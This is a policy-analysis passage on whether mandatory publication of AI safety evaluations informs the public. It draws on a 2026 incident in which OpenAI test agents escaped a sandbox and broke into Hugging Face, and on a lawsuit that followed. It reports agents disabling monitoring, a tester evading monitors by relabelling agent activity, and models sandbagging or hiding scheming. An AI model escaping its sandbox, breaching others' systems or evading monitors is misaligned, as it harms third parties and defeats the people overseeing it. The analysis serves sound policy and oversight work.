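In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. The agents escaped from their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The harm therefore came from a safety evaluation,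 while the prototype was still unreleased.

A report published at release could have shown very little of this in advance. No report on the prototype was due. A report on the other model might have included a hacking score, from which readers would have learned that the model could break into networks, but not that OpenAI's sandbox had a way out. That weakness was in the company's own systems, which tests of a model don't usually measure. The table shows what different duties would probably have revealed.

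| Duty | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public report at release | Perhaps a hacking score for the released model | Nothing more until OpenAI released another model |
| Confidential quarterly summary for California | Any assessment OpenAI had made of catastrophic risk from internal use | An updated summary, still confidential |
| Public quarterly report | Earlier escapes, if OpenAI had noticed them and the law covered them | An account within about three months |
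| Assessors inside the company | Flaws in the sandbox, if they tested it | An investigation that could start almost at once |

California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before July that its agents were getting out of the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the company had published those signs, an outside security expert might have asked about the sandbox.

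But a company can only publish what it has noticed. In May, OpenAI agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report from 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the break-in weeks earlier and kept it quiet. A duty to report incidents would have made that harder, but it might not have revealed the break-in before the July attack, because OpenAI may not have known about it by then.

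SB 53's duty to report incidents fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. The attack killed nobody and seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the act covers deception of the developer only in narrow circumstances. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft from June 2026 whose definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm. That would make the attack easier to cover, but the draft leaves out deception altogether.

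### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit rests on two general laws, neither of them written for AI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains both claims:

- The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
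- A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California says the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society.

The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, which would matter far less than an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. The court could count violations differently.

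No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

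The suit partly supports both sides of the argument about publication. The nuisance claim concerns conduct, so California could have brought it even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety. The deception claim does depend on public statements, because the state has to compare what OpenAI said with what it did. But a lawsuit is a slow way to control a dangerous test. California sued four months after the attack, and general laws gave OpenAI no specific standard for a safe sandbox beforehand.

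### Credit without restraint

Some campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, think evaluations can do harm. They argue that a test protects people only if somebody must act on the result. Without that duty, the developer gains a reputation for caution and goes ahead anyway. Testing may also draw money and talent away from the campaign for binding laws. When an evaluator announces that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe, the public and politicians may relax when they should be preparing for the next model.

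These campaigners also think that when experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to prove that it is safe. Evaluators usually look for evidence of danger instead, and if they find none, the company proceeds.

Suppose five of 100 new models are dangerous. Tests clearly show that three models are dangerous and 60 are safe. Results for the other 37 are inconclusive, and two of those models are dangerous.

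| Rule | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must prove danger | 97 | 2 | 0 |
| Companies must prove safety | 60 | 0 | 35 |

The right rule depends on how much harm the two dangerous models could do. Holding back 35 useful models looks excessive if each dangerous model might disrupt some hospitals for a week, but it looks like a small loss if either might kill millions of people. Publishing all 100 results would help people choose between the rules, but it wouldn't stop the release of the two dangerous models.

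Defenders of evaluation reply that evaluators make stronger laws easier to pass, because a legislature can't enforce a limit nobody knows how to measure. If evaluators have already worked out the tests, a new law only has to make them compulsory and attach consequences to the results. American drug regulation also grew in stages. A 1962 reform first required manufacturers to prove that a new drug works, and it strengthened an agency that already existed.

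They can also point to direct improvements. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors didn't see it. METR also found that Anthropic wasn't monitoring some of the helpers its agents created, and the company fixed this within 24 hours, though no law required it to.

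The campaigners' claim that no evaluation can bind a company is also out of date in Europe, where the Commission can now restrict or withdraw a model, though it remains largely true of American statutes. Their warning about undeserved credit is most convincing when a company names its outside testers but doesn't publish what they found, because readers may take the names as a sign of approval.

### Assessors inside the company

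Outside testers have mostly examined models over the internet shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives several reasons to examine them earlier and more closely. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model's output mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. A tendency to scheme can also grow during training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning, leaving no visible trace in the finished model.

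Anthropic's automated tests failed to detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Publishing every result from those tests would have reassured readers about a dangerous model.

The proposed remedy is to give outside assessors the same access as the company's own risk staff. They would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what limits it puts on them, and whether its models follow their instructions and goals. The assessors would stay permanently, since a company can change its internal models and tools soon after a short visit. Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US government, for example, keeps at least two at each nuclear plant.

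Embedded assessors still need a way to tell the public what they find. The paper's four levels of disclosure involve a trade-off between what readers learn and what companies will accept:

| Level | What readers can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Puts no public pressure on the company |
| A statement that a review took place | Whether outsiders had access | Readers may take it as approval |
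| A summary | The findings, the assessors' access and the main uncertainties | Readers can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report | Methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | Takes longer and carries more risk of exposing secrets |

The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could correct errors and redact sensitive details, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. It would also have to publish a plan for responding to the assessors' recommendations.

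METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell short of this standard. They couldn't query the model involved, and so much had happened that they relied on often-unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Under the terms of the investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. They still published a detailed report, which included an account of how much the redactions mattered.

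A detailed report doesn't oblige the company to change anything. The paper therefore proposes that assessors take serious findings to a senior safety official at the company, then to its board, and in exceptional cases to the government. This would get the evidence to people who can act, but the assessors couldn't stop a test or a release. American meat inspection is stricter, because a plant can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. The paper concedes that while assessments remain voluntary, companies may turn away assessors who can report them to the government.

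### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

Illinois will be the first of the three states with frontier safety laws to require an outside check. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the part of SB 315 that covers safety frameworks. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the act, not whether its model is safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily. California's SB 813 is weaker still, because it provides for official verification organisations but lets developers ignore them.

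The federal government has asked for auditors sooner. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam counts the accord among the voluntary, industry-led measures that the administration has largely favoured.

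The White House has since created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. But a company that missed the deadline would apparently break a promise rather than a law, and hiring an auditor doesn't by itself make any findings public.

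### Who could stop a model under the federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger duties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would have required companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since revised the bill, two rival proposals have appeared, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own.

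| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a model | Effect on state safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent organisations with a government licence | The Commerce Secretary | Overrides state rules on audits, incidents and risk disclosure |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides them |
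| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger laws in place |

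The last column matters for publication because a federal act that overrides state law could eliminate SB 53's transparency reports unless it replaces them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws. A Senate draft from September included the same kind of override, along with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under the three latest bills, companies would still have to publish what the states require.

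The proposals also differ on whether private organisations should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the July bill, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI develops too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But competition can lower standards. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result, but sets no standards for evaluators to meet. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

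Licences would limit that problem, and government testing would avoid it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. But it warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as effective as the federal testing centre's capacity allows.

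Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest bar for stopping a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause harm on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

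The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead. The Hugging Face attack alone probably wouldn't have met the threshold, though officials could have cited it as evidence of a larger danger.

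Anthropic's concern behind this design is reasonable. In June 2026 the government forced it to withdraw two models under export controls whose legal basis members of both parties questioned. A court could prevent officials from blocking a model out of political hostility. But a judge can provide that protection without considering the whole case anew, for example by reviewing an official's decision within a few days. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws. Amodei's outline of 30 November was tougher. It would let the government block unsafe models and possibly make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

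The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the bills in the table. According to Hashim and colleagues, evaluators would test models before internal as well as external use, which would have covered OpenAI's prototype if the company wanted to use it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions against third parties, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. The federal testing centre could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research.

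Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. They think no test result should allow a company to build a system that people can't control.

### What publication can do sooner

Supporters of compulsory publication can accept many of these criticisms and still want to start with publication. SB 53 already applies, while Congress has passed none of the stronger bills. Saxena reports that eleven narrower AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told him that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, and could move quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes signs of a consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety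 frameworks.

The November 2026 elections may help the stronger bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but says it is unclear what form action on AI will take. President Trump could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted, so Democrats would need Republican help.

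Published findings can supply evidence for stronger measures. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both voluntarily. Other companies may conclude from the lawsuit that publishing less is safer, and a legal duty to publish would remove that option.

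The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, government standards and routine testing would begin around July 2028. Until then, legislators and outside experts would depend heavily on what companies published to judge whether those standards were likely to be strict enough.

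## Whether published results tell readers what they need

Until stricter laws take effect, legislators and outside experts will judge frontier models largely by what companies publish. Published reports help them only if they show how dangerous a model is, how sure the testers are, and how the model compares with others. Supporters of mandatory publication assume that reports can do this, while people who prefer to rely on officials or resident inspectors tend to doubt it. Studies of published reports mostly support the doubters' view, but most of these studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, before any American law required such reports.

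### Results with and without safeguards

A model might complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks when testers remove its safeguards, and 2% when the safeguards are on. The model would look alarming if the company published only the first figure, and safe if it published only the second. The 60% shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do if the company let people download the model, while the 2% shows what an ordinary customer could get out of it.

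Readers also need both figures to judge the safeguards. A weaker model that completes 3% of the tasks without safeguards and 2% with them would have the same reassuring published score, even though its safeguards stop only a third of the tasks it can do. If its successor could do 60% of the tasks and had equally poor safeguards, it would complete 40% of them for any customer who asked.

If a reported attack success rate of 2% is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A report should therefore also include how many attempts the testers made.

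Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for publishing both kinds of result, along with evidence of how hard the safeguards are to get round. They surveyed what leading companies had disclosed about models that were mostly from 2024:

| Company and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
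| OpenAI, o1 | Scores and methods for weapons tasks | Scores and methods for weapons tasks |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | A statement that refusals had increased, without rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons, which didn't say whether safeguards were on | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | None | A brief test on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
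| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Only OpenAI published results that let readers compare its models' performance with and without safeguards. Google did not, which mattered because customers could retrain Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked. Researchers say this made its safeguards trivial to remove. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its model but did not say how often that version still refused. Readers needed that figure because a model that refuses some test questions looks less capable than it is. Outside evaluators mostly couldn't fill these gaps, because they usually tested models with the safeguards on.

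A developer could reply that one good argument for a model's safety is enough. If the model can't help make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses to, and if it reliably refuses, it matters less what it could do otherwise. Bowen and colleagues answer that readers also use the results to plan for the next model, which may be more capable, and to prepare for someone breaking the safeguards. This seems right for a law meant to inform the public, though a single argument might be enough to justify a particular release.

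Testing without safeguards is also risky because the company may have to build a version of the model that never refuses, and someone could steal it. Partly for this reason, the researchers don't ask companies to publish everything. They propose telling the public at least whether a model crossed each threshold, and giving the full results to approved government bodies, which would write public summaries. Their proposal deals mainly with people misusing a model, and they accept that it barely addresses models that deceive their testers.

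Some cards have improved since then. In 2026 Anthropic reported a manipulation result for a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals, and OpenAI gave scores for how safely Astra handled dangerous biology requests. But the American laws require neither figure, so a company can still publish whichever results are more flattering.

### How much a clean result rules out

Safety reports often include results of the form "we ran the test and saw nothing harmful". How much such a result shows depends on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that 50 runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. Testers who saw no harmful result in 50 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit.

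| Runs with no harmful result | Highest true rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Harmful runs per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The runs must also be independent. If testers run ten scenarios five times each, and the model always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, the 50 runs provide no more evidence than ten would. A report that gives only the total would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

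Showing that a model is dangerous takes far fewer runs than showing that it is safe. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's simulated network in all 12 attempts. By the same calculation, its true success rate could be as low as 78%, but even that would be alarming. A short report can therefore justify alarm more easily than the reassurance companies mostly want to give.

Readers need to know how many questions a test used, as well as the percentages, to judge which differences between models are reliable. Bowen and colleagues put only 39 chemistry requests to four models from 2024. Three of them (o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) complied with 10% to 15%, or roughly four to six requests. Five out of 39 is consistent with any true rate from about 6% to 27%, so the test can't rank those three. GPT-4o complied with about half, which implies a range of roughly 36% to 66%, so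 its safeguards against requests of this kind were almost certainly weaker than those of the other three.

### Why scores from different companies are hard to compare

Suppose two companies test identical models on the same 100 hacking tasks. The first allows one attempt at each task, while the second allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt works. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the first company will report a score of about 20% and the second about 89%. The second company's model will appear more dangerous only because the company tested it more thoroughly. A law that required companies to publish their scores, but not to describe their elicitation methods, would therefore put the more careful company at a disadvantage.

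Companies test their models on different tasks. OpenAI's 41 debugging problems come from its own experiments, so nobody outside the company can run them on a Claude model. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a company that treats low scores on such tasks as evidence of safety must assume that it has thought of all the important ways the model could do harm, that a model that fails the substitute task can't do the real, more dangerous one, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

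Barnett and Thiergart think companies might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the testers know as much about weapons as an attacker would. They see no way yet to justify them for models acting on their own, which might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately perform worse.

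Two companies may reach opposite verdicts from the same score if they set different thresholds. On Bowen and colleagues' multiple-choice chemistry test, GPT-4o and o1 scored at least 70%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Both OpenAI models would count as dangerous under a 60% threshold, but none of the four would under an 80% threshold. Readers therefore learn little from "below our threshold" unless the company states the threshold.

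Even a precise threshold can leave readers unsure what a score means. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher describes what followed in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for tougher rules. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That model could be more honest or just tuned to pass, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Still, people could notice the earlier breach only because the score was published.

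Readers also have reason to be cautious about verdicts because a company can lose a lot of money by reaching an unfavorable one. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, as saying that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but outsiders can check this only if the company publishes the evidence behind its verdicts.

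Sometimes readers can't tell which model a report describes. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and its score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. If so, customers used the new model for a week while the only published evaluations covered Gemini 3 Pro.

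In a June 2026 critique of OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology observed that comparable transparency reports depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. Comparing models from the same company is easier. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor the same hacking challenges, so readers can trust that Astra's much higher score reflects a real advance. A law requiring each developer to repeat some of its old tests on every new model could produce useful information quite soon, even if nobody can yet rank developers against each other.

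### What studies of published reports have found

The largest study of report quality leaves out the dangers that frontier safety laws cover. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outside evaluators. The researchers scored them on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute because those dealt with subjects like biosecurity.

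Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, but only the developer can say reliably where its data came from or what it paid its moderators. Developers interviewed for the study said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they needed them to win customers or comply with the law. This is some of the better evidence for a duty to publish, because it suggests that companies disclose what customers or the law require. The evidence is indirect, though, because source collection ended in October 2025 and the study didn't cover weapons or loss of control.

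Under SB 53, a company's own safety framework determines which assessments it has to summarise, so a vague framework can produce a vague report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, the part of the assessment that includes transparency, was 20%. Much better frameworks were already feasible, since a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on risk governance.

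The graders found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Outsiders often can't tell from such wording whether a company has kept its promises. The low scores don't prove that the companies' tests were poor, because Stelling and colleagues marked written commitments rather than conduct, and they held a young industry to standards that other industries took decades to develop.

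Several of those frameworks have since changed, not always for the better. Gallagher reports that, to satisfy SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner framework that has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 the company removed that policy's central promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Making the frameworks enforceable may have given companies a reason to promise less in them.

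Reports on outside testing have similar weaknesses. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about the evaluators' methods. The format and substance of the reporting vary by developer, auditor and audit, and some analyses found that its quality had declined over time. The paper appeared in January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, so it describes voluntary reporting and can't show whether the law has helped.

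*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic about compulsory reports. It accepts that a developer could understate a risk if no outsider can check, but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead. The framework and the reports form a written record, which regulators and others can use against the company if its claims turn out to be false or incomplete. The Midas Project soon tried to use OpenAI's record this way.

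### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires. The framework names four risk categories (cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and describes risk tiers from one to three. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tier in any category.

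The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because of the Hugging Face attack that July. At tier 2 for loss of control, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. At tier 3, monitoring can't reliably show whether it is escaping human control. If OpenAI had published a tier, readers would have known which description the company thought fitted Astra.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said it publishes its findings in system cards and assesses models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. The older framework produced Astra's Critical rating for hacking, but according to the Midas Project, it has no category for loss of control.

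OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports both sides. In it, OpenAI promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except for risks from AI that improves itself. OpenAI also promises to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but it doesn't clearly promise to publish a tier. Forlini writes that OpenAI says it will assign each new model a tier in every category, which goes further than the document does.

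Other passages support the complaint. OpenAI states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. It documents the results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report under California's SB 53. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under this framework, the law entitled the public to a summary. If it didn't, it should be able to explain why an assessment was not practicable for a model it considered so dangerous in other ways.

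OpenAI could also argue that the Astra card already contains such a summary without the label. The debugging test bears on self-improvement, which the framework lists under loss of control, and the simulation of more than 54,000 tasks measured misaligned behaviour. A reader can even guess the missing tier for hacking, because the Critical rating sounds much like tier 3. But a reader interested in loss of control would have to collect results from different parts of the card and guess what OpenAI concluded from them. The complaint therefore seems stronger as a claim that OpenAI owed readers a recognisable assessment of loss of control than as a claim that it had to print a tier.

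In February 2026 the Midas Project had its second dispute with OpenAI over the wording of a framework. It complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High for hacking, without the safeguards against misalignment that the rating required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that kind of independence. In both disputes, outsiders could notice a discrepancy from what was published but could not resolve it.

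California's lawsuit has not resolved it either. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the Attorney General opened a formal investigation in September, the month of the second complaint, and subpoenaed OpenAI. That investigation concerned the Hugging Face attack. The suit he filed in November relies on general laws, so the court may never have to decide what OpenAI should have published under SB 53.

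The suit suggests how incomplete the public record was. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the more than 80 losses of control OpenAI admitted to exceed both the number it had made public and the number outside researchers had found. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

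On 16 September, two days after Forlini's article, OpenAI published a new policy on disclosing incidents. The company promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The policy could make the record of incidents more complete, but it doesn't supply the missing risk assessments.

### What reporting standards ask for

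The AAIMES Network's guidance would solve many of these problems if companies followed it. Evaluators who follow it report the purpose, method, model version, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and explain what kind of use a test represents. Putting each question to a model once gives some evidence of what a typical user would see, but much less of what an attacker could get by rephrasing the question hundreds of times.

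The guidance also covers how evaluators mark answers. Companies often use a second AI model as the judge, and it can make systematic mistakes, such as counting a partial answer as a refusal. Evaluators should identify the judge, give its instructions, and say how much people checked its decisions. They should also say when the questions were written and in which languages, and whether most models already score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

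Small differences between scores need the same care. In the network's example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the second model may not be better.

An invented example shows how little space a good summary needs. A company could satisfy the American laws, at least arguably, by writing that its model "remained below our threshold for biological risk". It could instead write this:

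> Specialists wrote 200 weapons-related biology questions in March 2026. We gave version 3.1 of the model one attempt at each. Without safeguards it answered 120 correctly (60%; 95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). With safeguards it answered 4 (2%; 1% to 5%). An AI model marked the answers. Biologists checked 50 of the marks and disagreed with 3. We would have treated a score above 70% without safeguards as crossing our threshold. We designed, paid for and ran this test ourselves.

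The second version contains no weapons information and probably no trade secret. A reader can see that the model is close to the threshold, that the safeguards work against a single attempt, that nobody has tried repeated attacks, and that the company judged its own model. The testers would have recorded nearly all of this anyway, so writing it up would take little extra work.

Barnett and Thiergart would also require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the justification was inadequate. A publication law could require this disclosure without including the power to halt development. In the biology example, the company would have to explain why a model that can't answer the 200 questions also couldn't help someone in a laboratory. If it had no good answer, readers would know that the score measured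 only performance on those questions and didn't prove the model was safe.

Nobody enforces the network's guidance, and the network warns that overly rigid standards could encourage companies to game them. It prefers flexible templates, such as one from the American testing centre. The companies may soon write their own standards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi welcomed news that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. Shared tests and definitions from such a body could make their scores comparable for the first time, but the companies would choose the measures by which readers judge them. Gallagher points to American accounting as an alternative, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

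### What would show that a duty to publish works

A study of whether compulsory publication informs readers should compare the results in system cards from before and after January 2026, because the number and length of reports wouldn't show this. Graders who didn't know the dates would check whether each result came with the facts in the biology example: the model version, the number of tasks and attempts, the uncertainty, scores with and without safeguards, and the threshold.

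The study would also need a comparison group, because reporting might have improved without a law. Results on bias and privacy could serve as one, since they appear in the same cards but mostly fall outside SB 53. If the share of required facts reported after the law rose from 40% to 70% for catastrophic risks, but from 40% to 50% for bias and privacy, the law would seem to account for about 20 points of the 30-point rise. That estimate could be too high if companies had moved staff from bias reports to weapons reports. New York and Illinois won't provide a cleaner comparison in 2027, because their laws cover largely the same companies as California's.

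A complete report can still mislead, so a second study should test whether reports help readers predict later test results. Researchers could give one group of experts the published safety results for several new models, and another group only the models' coding and mathematics scores. Both groups would predict how the models will perform in a government institute's next round of tests. If the first group's predictions were clearly better, that would suggest the safety reports contain useful information that the coding and mathematics scores don't.

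If most summaries still give a verdict without a number after two years of mandatory publication, or if the two groups of experts predict equally well, then requiring a summary without specifying its contents will have failed to inform the public. New York's office could then use its rulemaking power to specify what a summary must contain, while California would probably have to amend its statute.

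## Whether compulsory publication changes conduct and trust

A duty to publish makes AI safer only if the company publishes the report, somebody understands it, that person can act on it, and the company responds. For example, a biosecurity specialist might read that a model came close to the threshold for helping people build weapons and warn a large customer, who presses the company to tighten its safeguards. If each of the four steps works 70% of the time, all four will work only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

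Managers who know that a bad score will become public might also fix the safeguards first and publish a good score. Outsiders would then see no reaction to publication, even though the law had worked. Researchers who study disclosure laws therefore try to compare conduct with and without a duty to publish. They have studied clinical trials, restaurant hygiene and heart surgery, where the duties are much older than those for AI.

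### Clinical trial results

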